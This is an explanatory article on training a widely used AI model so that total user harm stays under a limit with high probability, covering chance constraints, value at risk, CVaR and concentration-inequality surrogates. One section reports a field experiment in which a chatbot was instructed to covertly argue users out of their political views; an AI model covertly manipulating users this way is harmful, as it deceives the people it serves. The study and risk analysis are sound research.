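# Keeping the total harm of a widely used AI model under a limit with high probability

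## What does it mean to keep total harm under a limit with high probability?

A widely used AI model, such as one behind a popular chatbot, answers millions of people using the same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most of those people are not harmed by it. A few may act on a wrong medical answer or lose money to faulty code, and many more may suffer harm too slight to notice. The total harm can be large even when the average harm per person is close to zero. Developers can train the model to make the total as small as possible on average. Alternatively, they can set a limit on the total for a stated period and train the model to stay below it with high probability. Mathematicians call this kind of requirement a chance constraint, and planners and investors have used the idea since the 1950s.

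### Total harm and the limit

Let N be the number of people who use the model during the period, say a month, and let θ (theta) stand for the model's parameters. Write X_i(θ) for the harm that the model causes to user i. This is a random quantity, because it depends on what the person asks, which answer the model happens to produce and what the person then does. In the simplest case X_i is 1 if the model harms the user and 0 if it does not, but it can equally be an amount, such as money lost. Total harm is the sum over all users:

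S(θ) = X_1(θ) + X_2(θ) + … + X_N(θ)

The harm limit L is the level that the total harm S should not exceed, and the exceedance probability, P(S > L), is the probability that it does. The harm rate is the average harm per user or, if each user is either harmed or not, the share of users whom the model harms.

If a model has 100 million users and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of coming to harm in the period, the expected total is 1,000 harms. If the limit is 1,100, the safety margin (the gap between expected total harm and the limit) is 100. Whether 100 is enough depends on how far the total tends to differ from 1,000.

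The mean, or expected value, of a random quantity is its average over all the ways the period could turn out, weighted by their probabilities. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, gives the typical size of a deviation in the original units (here, harms). Two users' harms are independent if knowing one doesn't change the probabilities for the other. The mean of the total harm is always the sum of the users' means, but the variance of the total is generally not the sum of their variances unless the users' harms are independent.

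A harm that occurs with probability p has variance p(1 − p). With independent users, the total has variance Np(1 − p), which here is almost exactly 1,000, so the standard deviation is about 32. The limit is therefore a little more than three standard deviations above the mean, and the probability of exceeding it is slightly under 1 in 1,000.

The total is likely to stay under the limit here largely because the model has so many users. With 1 million users at the same harm rate, the expected number of harms would be 10, and a limit in the same proportion would be 11. The standard deviation would be about 3, so the total would exceed the limit roughly 30% of the time. The mean grows in proportion to the number of users, N, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of N, so the total becomes more predictable relative to its size. By the law of large numbers, the average harm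 per user gets close to the harm rate as more independent users join.

Under that law, the spread of total harm shrinks relative to the mean as users are added, but the spread itself still grows. In the example, going from 1 million users to 100 million raises the standard deviation of total harm from about 3 to about 32. The economist Paul Samuelson made a similar point in *Risk and Uncertainty*, where he disputed the belief that an insurer reduces its risk by insuring more ships. Doubling the number of ships makes a loss less probable, but it also doubles the range of possible losses. The law also doesn't lower the mean, because it only brings harm per user closer to whatever harm rate the model has.

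### A small push on everyone

Small effects cancel out across users only to the extent that they run in opposite directions. Political persuasion is a useful example because a recent field experiment measured how small the effect on each person can be. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks. They instructed one group's chatbot to argue, without arousing suspicion, against each person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

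Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations of the attitude scale, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. These shifts are equivalent to about 1 and 21 percentage points in a yes-or-no vote on a payment of $1,500 a month. The 1-point estimate is uncertain on its own, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, but the full three-question scale showed a small effect. The covert effect was weak partly because the subject seldom came up, and four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the argument.

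Now suppose that a chatbot with 100 million users raised support for some policy among them by 1 percentage point. The expected number of supporters would rise by 1 million. If users make up their minds independently, the random variation in that number has a standard deviation of at most 5,000. The increase is at least 200 times as large, and the ratio grows with the number of users. The law of large numbers doesn't cancel this effect, because a consistent shift in one direction changes the mean of the sum.

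In the experiment, the chatbot argued against each person's prior view, so supporters and opponents moved in opposite directions. In a real vote, these shifts would partly offset each other. A one-sided campaign might also have a larger or smaller effect than the average suggests, because opponents moved 0.057 standard deviations toward the policy, while supporters moved only 0.022 away from it. Velez and colleagues consider covert persuasion less dangerous than survey experiments imply, but they add that effects of this size could matter in a close election. Their chatbot was following instructions, but the arithmetic would be the same for an unintended lean acquired in training.

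### Three ways to pose the training problem

These definitions allow three different instructions to whoever trains the model:

1. Minimise expected total harm: choose θ to minimise E[S(θ)].
2. Maximise the probability of staying within the limit: choose θ to maximise P(S(θ) ≤ L).
3. Maximise usefulness under a chance constraint: choose θ to maximise U(θ) subject to P(S(θ) ≤ L) ≥ 1 − α.

E is the expected value, and U is a measure of usefulness, such as the share of tasks the model completes to the user's satisfaction. The number α (alpha) is the highest probability of exceeding the harm limit that the developer will tolerate. With α at 1%, the model in the running example comfortably satisfies the constraint.

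Minimising expected harm ignores the limit L. The tenth harm counts as much as the 1,101st, and because expected values add whether or not the harms are independent, it does not matter whether harms occur separately or together. Maximising the probability of staying within the limit accounts for how harms cluster, but considers only whether the total exceeds L, so totals of 1,101 and 50,000 are equally bad. Taken literally, both objectives also favour a model that refuses every request, at least if refusing harms no one. The chance-constrained problem avoids this by maximising usefulness subject to a condition on harm. However, once a model meets that condition, reducing harm further does not count in its favour.

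Samuelson was wary of judging by probabilities alone and found two faults in the rule "choose whichever option will more probably leave you better off". Following the rule means accepting a bet that wins a million dollars with probability 0.51 and loses a million with probability 0.49, which few people would accept. The rule can also rank X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. A fixed harm limit avoids this circularity because it ranks models by a single number, P(S ≤ L), but it shares the first fault because it ignores the size of an unlikely loss.

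### Safety first and heating oil

The probability objective has an early source in finance, A. D. Roy's 1952 Econometrica article "Safety First and the Holding of Assets". Roy's investor picks the portfolio least likely to return less than some disastrous level. *Risks and rewards minimizing shortfall probability* recounts that Roy worked this out with Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the probability of a large deviation using only the mean and the variance, so the investor need not know the full distribution of returns. In effect, the rule uses the number of standard deviations between the expected result and disaster. For the model with 100 million users, that number is 100 divided by 32, or about 3.2.

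The chance constraint came from the problem of scheduling heating oil production when demand depends on the weather (Charnes, Cooper and Symonds, 1958, *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*). Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) recall in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* that the planners first treated the weather as an opponent in a game, so their plans guarded against a "clairvoyant malevolence" that weather does not have. Standard Oil of New Jersey meant to supply all demand, but some cold spells would require more oil than it could deliver, and a few already had. The planners therefore looked for a way to write down a policy that would hold almost all of the time, and to find the best plan consistent with it.

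An AI developer is in much the same position, because if each of 100 million users has some chance, however slight, of being harmed, no limit below 100 million is certain to hold. *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) describes chance constraints as a compromise for such cases, where requiring a condition to hold in every eventuality would be too costly or impossible. The general form is to minimise f(x) subject to Prob{F(x, ξ) ≤ 0} ≥ 1 − α, where x is the decision and ξ (xi) stands for everything random. Substituting θ for x, minus usefulness for f and S − L for F gives the third problem in the list above.

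Charnes and Cooper described three possible objectives in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963). Their "E model" maximises an expected value, their "V model" minimises a variance and their "P model" maximises a probability. They linked the P model to Herbert Simon's idea of "satisficing", which means looking for a result that is good enough instead of the best one. None of these models determines how small α should be. The same is true of the classical insurance theory set out in *Utility concept applied to the theory of insurance*, where a company chooses the reinsurance that maximises expected profit while keeping its probability of ruin below α, but has to choose α on grounds outside the theory.

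### Which probability?

Charnes and colleagues point out that a chance constraint can be interpreted in as many ways as the probability in it. For total harm, that probability could refer to at least three sources of uncertainty, which give very different answers for the same model.

The figure of slightly under 1 in 1,000 accounts only for chance variation among 100 million users, assuming that the harm rate is known and that harm strikes each user independently. Some events, however, affect many users at once. If there is a 5% chance that a faulty update raises everyone's risk by half for the whole period, the probability of exceeding the limit is about 5%, and adding more users won't lower it.

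Uncertainty about the harm rate can also raise the probability of exceeding the limit. Suppose the developer's tests cannot distinguish a rate of 8 in a million from a rate of 12 in a million, and the developer thinks the two equally likely. Expected total harm is still 1,000, but the lower rate produces about 800 harms, safely under the limit of 1,100, and the higher rate produces about 1,200, almost certainly over it. The exceedance probability is therefore close to one half. If the developer ran the model for many periods with the same risk of a faulty update in each, it would break the limit in about one period in twenty. With the unknown rate, it would break the limit in nearly every period or almost none, and it does not know which, so the probability of one half does not predict how often the limit will be broken.

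Engineers who study the reliability of structures have names for this difference. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. The two usually occur together. Li, in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, gives the example of wind on a building. The wind varies randomly, and engineers have only a limited record from which to estimate how much it varies. Similarly, whether an individual user is harmed is a matter of chance, and the harm rate has to be estimated from limited data. Measurement can reduce the uncertainty about that rate, which is one use for figures such as OpenAI's estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental-health emergency.

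Until it has better measurements, the developer has to decide how the constraint should account for its uncertainty about the harm rate. Suppose it is 99.5% sure that the rate is 8 in a million and allows a 0.5% chance that it is 12. Averaged over both possibilities, the probability of exceeding the limit is about 0.5%, which satisfies a constraint with α at 1%. A stricter developer could require the constraint to hold at every rate it has not ruled out. Nemirovski and Shapiro call a constraint that must hold for every distribution in a given set an ambiguous chance constraint. The same model would fail this stricter test, because at 12 in a million it would almost certainly cause more than 1,100 harms. For the model to pass with α at 1%, the developer would have to rule out every rate above about 10.2 in a million, however unlikely it already thought those rates were.

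## When does this objective differ from minimising expected harm?

If a developer knows the harm rate and users come to harm independently, keeping total harm under a limit with high probability is almost the same as capping expected harm. The two objectives differ when total harm is hard to predict, because a model with fewer expected harms can then be more likely to exceed the limit.

### The limit as a ceiling on expected harm

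Write μ (mu) for the harm rate and σ (sigma) for the standard deviation of one user's harm. If users' harms are independent and share these values, total harm has mean Nμ and standard deviation σ√N. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent quantities, none of which dominates the rest, approximately follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. The probability of staying within the limit then depends only on how many standard deviations separate the mean from the limit:

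P(S ≤ L) ≈ Φ((L − Nμ)/(σ√N))

Φ(x) (capital phi) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is no more than x standard deviations above its mean. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(3.09) is 0.999.

To satisfy P(S ≤ L) ≥ 1 − α, the fraction inside Φ must be at least z, the number for which Φ(z) = 1 − α. Rearranging gives a rule for expected harm:

Nμ ≤ L − zσ√N

The term zσ√N is the safety margin. For rare yes-or-no harms, as in the running example, σ√N is close to the square root of the expected total. With a limit of 1,100 and α at 0.1%, the largest permitted expected total m solves m + 3.09√m = 1,100, so m is about 1,002. The margin is about 98 harms, or 9% of the limit.

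With 100 times as many users and a limit of 110,000, the permitted expected total is about 108,980 and the margin shrinks to 0.9%. That is 10 billion users, more than there are people, but the figures are the same for 100 million users and a harm 100 times as common. For many small independent harms, the chance constraint is therefore almost a constraint on the mean. The first two training problems also have the same solution in this case. (L − m)/√m falls as m rises, so the model with the fewest expected harms is also the most likely to stay within the limit.

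Margins measured in standard deviations are common in engineering and finance. In *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Rockafellar (2007) presents them as a great improvement on requiring only that a limit hold on average, which he calls "generally ridiculous" for something like the safety of a building. A model with an expected total of exactly 1,100 harms meets a limit of 1,100 on average but exceeds it in about half of all periods. If users are independent, a small reduction is enough to fix this, since preventing 98 of those 1,100 expected harms lowers the probability of exceeding the limit from about one half to 1 in 1,000.

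Requiring the mean plus 3.09 standard deviations to stay under the limit can give badly wrong results if the total does not follow a bell curve. Suppose a model causes 1,000 harms every month, and then the developer introduces a 1% chance that the service is offline for the whole month and causes none. The mean falls to 990, but the standard deviation rises from zero to about 99. The mean plus 3.09 standard deviations therefore rises from 1,000 to nearly 1,300, so the model can now fail a limit it used to meet, although it never causes more harm than before. Rockafellar rejects the rule as a general measure of risk because it allows this kind of reversal.

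### How abruptly the probability changes

The normal formula gives these probabilities for a limit of 1,100:

| Expected harms | Standard deviation | Probability of exceeding 1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 0.08% |
| 1,050 | 32 | 6% |
| 1,100 | 33 | 50% |
| 1,150 | 34 | 93% |
| 1,200 | 35 | 99.8% |

The formula slightly understates the smallest of these, because counts of rare events have a somewhat longer tail above the mean than below it. An exact calculation for 1,000 expected harms gives about 0.09%.

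A developer minimising expected harm values every 50 harms prevented equally. Under the probability objective, cutting expected harms from 1,300 to 1,250 earns almost no credit, because the model is practically certain to exceed the limit either way. Cutting them from 1,100 to 1,050 raises the probability of staying within the limit by 44 percentage points, while cutting them from 1,000 to 950 raises it by less than a tenth of a point. A developer who maximises usefulness under the chance constraint therefore has an incentive to let expected harms rise to about 1,002, the most the constraint allows.

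The steepness also makes the constraint sensitive to errors in the estimated harm rate. If the true rate is 5% higher than the developer believes, the expected total is 1,050 instead of 1,000, and the probability of exceeding the limit is about 75 times what the developer calculated. The same error has a larger effect at the larger scale if the developer has used up the whole allowance. With a limit of 110,000 and 108,980 expected harms, it raises the expected total to about 114,400, which makes the model almost certain to exceed the limit.

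### A lower average with a longer tail

So far the standard deviation has followed from the mean. If two models can have different spreads, the one with the lower expected total may be more likely to exceed the limit. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a car that can reach its goal by either of two paths. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, with rewards for what it should do and, in this version, costs for what it should avoid. A system trained to keep expected cost down would take path 1, which has the lower average cost but a longer tail of very high costs. If any cost above 10 counts as a catastrophe, however, path 2 is safer, because its cost is less likely to exceed 10.

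The same reversal can happen with total harm. Suppose one model causes 1,000 harms on average, with a standard deviation of 200, and another causes 1,050, with a standard deviation of 32. The model with the lower mean has about a 31% chance of exceeding a limit of 1,100, while the other has about a 6% chance.

Most work on constrained reinforcement learning places the limit on expected cost, partly because that is much easier to optimise. Montenegro, Papini and colleagues (2024) observe in *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that expected cost may be an unreliable guide to safe behaviour, and that chance constraints have their own difficulties.

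Jung and colleagues restate the constraint as a limit on a quantile of cost, the level that cost exceeds with probability α. Cost exceeds the threshold with probability at most α exactly when this quantile is at or below the threshold. In finance, the quantile is called the value at risk. A harm limit with a chance constraint is therefore a cap on the value at risk of total harm, and the long argument over value at risk in finance applies to it directly.

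### Above the limit, variability helps

When expected harm is below the limit, a larger spread makes exceeding the limit more likely. With 1,000 expected harms, raising the standard deviation from 32 to 500 raises the probability of exceeding it from 0.08% to 42%. Independent yes-or-no harms at this rate can't produce a spread that large, but a single event that affected many users at once could.

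When expected harm is above the limit, the effect reverses. A model with 1,150 expected harms has about a 7% chance of staying within 1,100 if the standard deviation is 34, and about a 46% chance if it is 500. A developer maximising the probability of compliance would choose the more variable model, even if its expected total rose to 1,300, because it would still have about a 34% chance of compliance. But with 1,150 expected harms each, the more variable model exceeds the limit by about 420 harms on average in the months when it fails, compared with about 55 for the steadier one.

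Biologists have described the same incentive in hungry animals. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* recounts an experiment in which Caraco and colleagues let yellow-eyed juncos, a kind of songbird, choose between a feeder that always gave the same amount of seed and one that varied around the same average. The birds preferred the steady feeder when well supplied with energy and the variable one when short of it. The explanation, known as the energy budget rule, is that a bird short of energy would starve on the steady amount but might get enough from the variable feeder to survive. *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* reports that the evidence for the rule is mixed. The rats in that study avoided variable food patches when travel between patches was short and showed no preference when it was long.

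A starving bird has good reason to gamble, because it dies whether it falls one seed short or twenty. With total harm, however, the amount by which it exceeds the limit usually matters, since 1,600 injuries are worse than 1,150 even if both are over the limit.

The constrained version is less prone to this fault. If total harm is roughly normally distributed and α is below 50%, no model with expected harm above the limit can satisfy the constraint, so a developer cannot comply by making the total more variable. The incentive to add variance returns if the developer maximises the probability of staying under the limit, or starts with a model whose expected harm is over the limit and trains it by penalising the probability of exceeding it.

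### How far over the limit?

Even with a small α, a chance constraint can encourage a developer to do nothing about the worst outcomes. Basak and Shapiro's *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* derives the best strategy for an investor who maximises expected utility while keeping the probability of ending with wealth below a set floor to at most α. In good market conditions, this investor behaves much like an unconstrained one. In moderately bad conditions, the investor pays for protection that holds wealth exactly at the floor. The investor buys no protection against the worst conditions, which together have probability α, because insuring against them costs the most. When a large loss occurs, it is larger than it would have been without the constraint.

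Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg extended this analysis to the prices of stocks and options. In their model, investors who manage value at risk tend to make the market less volatile, but in some cases they also make extreme losses more likely. An AI developer could reason like Basak and Shapiro's investor. If guarding against an unlikely failure would make the model much less useful, and the failure's probability fits within α, the constraint gives the developer no reason to guard against it.

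Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues criticised value at risk more formally in *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999). They proposed four properties that any sensible measure of risk should have, and called measures with all four coherent. An option that never does worse than another should not have the higher risk. Adding a fixed loss should raise the risk by that amount, and doubling every loss should double the risk. The fourth property, subadditivity, is that the risk of two positions held together should not exceed the sum of their separate risks. Value at risk lacks this property.

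Suppose a developer runs two independent services, and each month each has a 0.6% chance of an incident that harms 10,000 people and otherwise causes no harm. With α at 1%, each service's value at risk is zero, because the chance of an incident is below 1%. The chance of at least one incident across both services is about 1.2%, so their combined value at risk is 10,000. A developer could therefore pass a test by dividing its products into small enough parts and having each assessed separately. Rockafellar argues for subadditivity for the same reason, because without it an investor might gain by splitting a portfolio into ever smaller pieces.

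The usual remedy is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over a specified worst fraction of outcomes. Acerbi and Tasche (2002) examined it in *Expected Shortfall*, another name for CVaR, as a coherent alternative to value at risk. In the example, the worst 1% of months for one service average 6,000 harms, because an incident occurs in 60% of them. The two services together have a CVaR of about 10,000, less than the 12,000 obtained by adding their separate CVaRs, so dividing the products no longer helps. CVaR can also serve as a surrogate for the exceedance probability during training.

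CVaR also takes account of the size of an overshoot. Suppose a model causes about 900 harms in an ordinary month but has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a failure that harms 50,000 people. Its expected total is about 925 and its exceedance probability is 0.05%, both lower than the running example's 1,000 and 0.08%. But its worst 0.1% of months average about 25,500 harms, compared with about 1,100 for the running example.

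For independent small harms, the choice between value at risk and CVaR makes little difference. Requiring the CVaR of the worst 0.1% of outcomes to stay within 1,100 permits about 994 expected harms, compared with 1,002 under the chance constraint. Value at risk also passes the subadditivity test when the totals are jointly normal and α is below 50%, because the standard deviation of a combined total never exceeds the sum of the separate standard deviations. The criticism of value at risk matters for models whose total harm has unusual tails, and their developers have to estimate how severe the rare outcomes are as well as how often they occur.

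Alternatively, the developer can add a second, higher limit with a smaller permitted probability of exceeding it, such as at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of more than 5,000 harms. The model with the rare failure would not meet this requirement. Rockafellar describes such a "staircase" of limits but treats it as provisional, because each step has the defects of a single chance constraint. For example, 50,000 harms still count the same as 500,000 if both are above the highest limit.

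Whether CVaR is the right choice depends on the purpose. Jung and colleagues note that an insurer setting premiums needs to know the average size of bad losses, while a maker of self-driving cars may need to guarantee the probability of an accident, which calls for a quantile. Capping CVaR at the limit also satisfies the chance constraint, because CVaR is never below value at risk, but it may rule out useful models that meet the constraint.

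### Where harm has a real threshold

Someone who cares only about expected harm would accept the model with the 50,000-person failure, because its average is lower. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether 50,000 harms in one month are worse than the same number spread over many years. They could be worse if they overwhelmed a service with fixed capacity, such as emergency care.

*Impact of Hospital Strain on Excess Deaths During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (French, Hulse and colleagues, 2021) estimated how deaths in the United States rose as intensive care units filled up. If these units reached 75% of capacity nationwide, the paper's statistical model predicted about 12,000 additional excess deaths (deaths beyond the number normally expected) two weeks later. Above 100% of capacity, it predicted about 80,000. Raising occupancy by a third would therefore come with more than six times as many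 additional deaths. The paper treats occupancy as a marker of wider strain, including curtailed services and people's reluctance to seek care, so full beds would not directly cause all of these deaths.

These estimates support giving extra weight to high totals, but the predicted deaths rise steeply without a sudden jump. A limit set at full capacity would ignore the thousands of deaths predicted below it. Rockafellar offers a more gradual option, minimising the expected value of a penalty that climbs faster as the total passes successive thresholds. This is the same as minimising expected harm if the penalty rises at a constant rate, and it is closer to setting a limit if the rate increases very sharply at one threshold. He cautions that it is hard to predict how a given penalty will shape the distribution of losses.

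A law can set an exact threshold even when the harm itself has none. NOAA Fisheries' *Hawaiʻi Shallow-set Longline Fishery Interactions with Leatherback Sea Turtles* explains that regulators allow the fleet 16 interactions with leatherback turtles a year. Observers on every trip keep count, and they had recorded 8 by 27 May 2026. The sixteenth interaction closes the fishery for the rest of the calendar year, even if it does no more harm to turtles than the fifteenth. The fleet therefore has reason to control the probability of reaching the cap. If interactions are independent, keeping that probability below 1% means keeping the expected number to about 8 a year. This margin is half the cap, compared with 9% in the example with 1,100 harms, because small counts vary more relative to their size.

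Pollution regulation involves a similar choice. Baldursson (2004) finds that if damage is proportional to emissions, a tax on each unit minimises the combined cost of damage and reducing emissions. If damage grows without bound beyond a critical level, tradable quotas, which cap the total, are optimal. Many harms from an AI model resemble the proportional case. When faulty code costs unconnected people money, the thousandth loss is generally no worse than the tenth, so the expected total is the better target. Rockafellar likewise considers averages suitable for long-running operations whose ups and downs can safely cancel out.

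Expected harm can also be the better target when a threshold exists but no one knows where it is. Suppose a public service would break down once the number of harms reached some threshold, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 500 to 2,000. Each additional harm within that range raises the probability of a breakdown by 1 in 1,500. As long as total harm stays in the range, the model with the lowest expected harm is therefore the least likely to cause a breakdown.

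## How do concentration inequalities make the problem trainable by gradient descent?

Gradient descent trains a neural network by repeatedly calculating how a measure of error would change with each parameter and adjusting all the parameters slightly to reduce it. To save computation, developers estimate each step from a minibatch, a small random sample of the data. The exceedance probability is hard to minimize this way because it depends on all users at once, and a small sample provides almost no information about it. A concentration inequality, which is an upper bound on the probability that a sum is far from its mean, can provide a smooth substitute, called a surrogate, with one term per user. If training brings the bound below α, the exceedance probability is also below α.

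### Why the exact probability is a poor target

A developer could estimate the probability of exceeding the harm limit by simulation. Each run would simulate a month of use by 100 million users, add up the harm, and record 1 if the total exceeded the limit and 0 otherwise. But with the same random draws, a very small change to the parameters almost always leaves the recorded value unchanged. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and doesn't show how to change the parameters to reduce the probability.

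Other methods compute a gradient from the probabilities of the model's answers, but almost all of their training signal comes from simulated months that break the limit. In the running example (100 million users, 1,000 expected harms and a limit of 1,100), about 1 month in 1,100 breaks the limit. Collecting ten such months would take more than a trillion simulated conversations.

One remedy is to replace the jump from 0 to 1 with a smooth slope. *A stochastic approximation method for approximating the efficient frontier* (Kannan and Luedtke, 2018) does this to directly minimise the probability of breaking a constraint. Its method draws new samples at every step because a fixed sample can create false solutions. In one two-variable problem, 10,000 fixed samples produced local minima far from those of the true problem. The method converges to a point where the gradient is zero, which may not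 be the best solution. A steep slope approximates the probability more accurately than a gentle one, but it brings back the zero gradients.

Smoothing doesn't split the problem by user, either. Minibatch stochastic gradient descent needs an objective that is a sum over samples, but a chance constraint depends on all the samples jointly, as Adam and Branda (2018) point out in *Machine learning approach to chance-constrained problems*. They store the most recent value for each simulated scenario and estimate the quantile from these values, some of which are outdated. The resulting gradients are biased, and Adam and Branda explain why the method should converge but don't prove that it does. For total harm, each scenario would be an entire month of use.

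Exact calculation can be infeasible too. Nemirovski and Shapiro cite Khachiyan's result about a weighted sum of independent quantities, each equally likely to take any value in a fixed range. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can compute the probability that such a sum stays under a limit in time polynomial in the number of quantities and the digits of accuracy. This does not rule out rough estimates, and the running example is easy to calculate because all its harms are the same size. According to *On safe tractable approximations of chance constraints* (Nemirovski, 2012), normally distributed data is essentially the only general case without such difficulties.

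A developer could therefore train on the normal formula from the previous section, which is smooth. But the formula is an approximation, so it can overestimate or underestimate the probability that total harm exceeds the limit. A concentration inequality gives an upper bound on that probability.

### The Chernoff bound, step by step

Choose any number s greater than zero. Total harm S reaches the limit L exactly when exp(sS) reaches exp(sL), where exp(x) means e to the power x. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches some level is at most its mean divided by that level. If the average is 10, for example, no more than a tenth of outcomes can be 100 or higher. Applied to exp(sS), this gives:

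P(S ≥ L) ≤ E[exp(sS)] / exp(sL)

Since S is a sum, exp(sS) is the product of the users' separate terms exp(sX_i). If users' harms are independent, the mean of the product is the product of the means:

E[exp(sS)] = E[exp(sX_1)] × E[exp(sX_2)] × … × E[exp(sX_N)]

Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum over users:

log P(S ≥ L) ≤ Σ log E[exp(sX_i)] − sL

This inequality holds for every positive s, so the developer can pick the s that minimizes the right-hand side, B(θ, s). The result is the Chernoff bound. A model with parameters θ satisfies the chance constraint if B(θ, s) is at most log α for some positive s.

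In the running example, each user has probability p of coming to harm, so E[exp(sX_i)] is 1 + p(exp(s) − 1). Because p is tiny, the logarithms add up to almost exactly 1,000(exp(s) − 1), so B is 1,000(exp(s) − 1) − 1,100s. B is smallest when exp(s) is 1.1, where s is about 0.095 and B is about −4.84. The probability of exceeding the limit is therefore at most exp(−4.84), or 0.79%.

The true probability is about 0.09%, so the bound is almost nine times too high. This error has little effect on how much harm is permitted, because the probability changes so abruptly near the limit. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the developer has to reduce expected harms to about 981, which is about 2% below the 1,002 that the normal formula allows.

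### Hoeffding, Bernstein and Chernoff compared

Calculating E[exp(sX)] exactly requires the full distribution of each user's harm. Several well-known inequalities replace the exact value with an upper bound that requires less information. Jacquet and Zorgati (2022), in *Tight Bound for Sum of Heterogeneous Random Variables*, classify many inequalities this way, including Hoeffding's and Bennett's.

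Let d be the safety margin. If each harm lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality is:

P(S ≥ L) ≤ exp(−2d²/N)

Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance of the total, V, and the most by which any user's harm can exceed its mean, b:

P(S ≥ L) ≤ exp(−d² / (2(V + bd/3)))

The table gives the results for the running example, along with the bounds from Markov's inequality, applied directly to total harm, and Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of the Chebyshev inequality that Roy used. Computing any of these bounds requires the expected total harm.

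| Inequality | Further information needed | Bound on the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Markov | None | 91% |
| Hoeffding | Independence, range of each harm | 99.98% |
| Cantelli | Variance of the total | 9.1% |
| Bernstein | Independence, variance, largest harm | 0.79% |
| Chernoff | Independence, distribution of each harm | 0.79% |
| Exact value | | 0.09% |

Hoeffding's inequality is useless here, worse than even Markov's, because it allows for the largest variance that a harm between 0 and 1 could have, which occurs when the model harms half its users. The total would then have a standard deviation of 5,000, so a margin of 100 would be negligible. Getting Hoeffding's bound down to 0.1% would require a margin of about 18,600 harms, many times the limit itself.

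Bernstein's inequality is almost as tight as the full Chernoff bound because it accounts for how rare the harms are. Bennett's is slightly tighter than Bernstein's and also gives 0.79%. In 500 random test cases with 10 or 100 variables each, Jacquet and Zorgati found that Cantelli's inequality could be tighter than the Chernoff-type bounds only when the probability was high, typically 20% or more. At the small probabilities that matter for a harm limit, the Chernoff-type bounds fall exponentially as the margin grows, while Cantelli's falls only with the square of the margin.

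For harms between 0 and 1, the developer needs to know only the harm rate, not the variance. Between 0 and 1, the curve exp(sx) lies below the straight line joining its endpoints, so a user with average harm μ has E[exp(sX)] of at most 1 + μ(exp(s) − 1). A yes-or-no harm with the same average has exactly this value, so the bound of 0.79% applies to any independent harms in that range with an expected total of 1,000.

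### An earlier use in communication networks

Network engineers were doing the same calculation by the early 1990s. *Effective bandwidth and admission control* (Girard, 2023) traces it to the problem of carrying new kinds of traffic. The telephone network gave each call a fixed 64 kilobits per second for as long as it lasted, which wasted capacity if a source sent data in bursts. Asynchronous transfer mode (ATM) let many such sources share a link. Its buffers were very small, so data could be lost when too many sources transmitted at once, yet the network guaranteed a loss of only about one packet in a billion. It could refuse new connections to meet that guarantee, so engineers needed a rule for how many to accept.

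If X is the rate at which a source transmits and the link's capacity takes the place of the harm limit, the Chernoff bound leads to such a rule. The effective bandwidth of a source is:

(1/s) log E[exp(sX)]

A source's effective bandwidth lies between its average rate and its peak rate. A source that sends 1 megabit per second for a tenth of the time has an average rate of 0.1 megabits per second and, with s set to 1, an effective bandwidth of about 0.16. The network can accept a group of sources if their total effective bandwidth, plus an allowance of log(1/α)/s for the permitted risk α, is no more than the capacity.

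The same formula gives each user of an AI model an effective harm. In the running example, with s at 0.095, the 1,000 expected harms become a total effective harm of about 1,049. Virtamo, in *Teletraffic Theory / Burst level*, uses the normal approximation to show that the effective bandwidth of each source approaches its average rate as more sources share the link. For the same reason, the safety margin per user shrinks as the number of users grows.

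*Notes on effective bandwidths* (Kelly, 1996) also presents effective bandwidth as a basis for setting charges, since it sums up a source's demands in one number. A developer could similarly add up the effective harms of separate features and see which use most of the limit. Girard doubts that the method carries over to today's internet, which doesn't guarantee any limit on data loss. The calculation is useful only to an operator that has a limit to keep and can refuse or reduce demand.

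### Which way the gradient points

For training, the developer needs the gradient of each user's term in the surrogate. Write ∇ for the gradient with respect to the parameters. If the amount of harm changes smoothly with the parameters, then:

∇ log E[exp(sX)] = s E[w ∇X], where w = exp(sX) / E[exp(sX)]

The weights w average to 1, and more harmful outcomes get larger weights. Minimising expected harm is the same as giving every outcome a weight of 1.

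A language model requires a different formula, because it chooses its words at random from probabilities that depend on the parameters. Changing the parameters doesn't make a given answer more or less harmful, only more or less likely. If p_θ(y) is the probability of answer y, then:

∇ log E[exp(sX)] = E[w ∇ log p_θ(y)]

A training step that follows this formula makes answers with large weights less likely. The average of ∇ log p_θ(y) is zero, so the developer can subtract 1 from every weight without changing the expected gradient, which usually makes the estimate less noisy. A harmless answer then has a weight of almost 0, and an answer that does harm X has a weight of about exp(sX) − 1.

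In the running example, that is about 0.1 for each harm. A developer minimising expected harm would use 1 for each harm and 0 otherwise, so the two gradients differ only in length. The same is nearly true whenever sX is small, because exp(sX) − 1 is close to sX. For many tiny independent harms, training on the bound is therefore almost the same as training to lower the mean, as the normal formula also implied.

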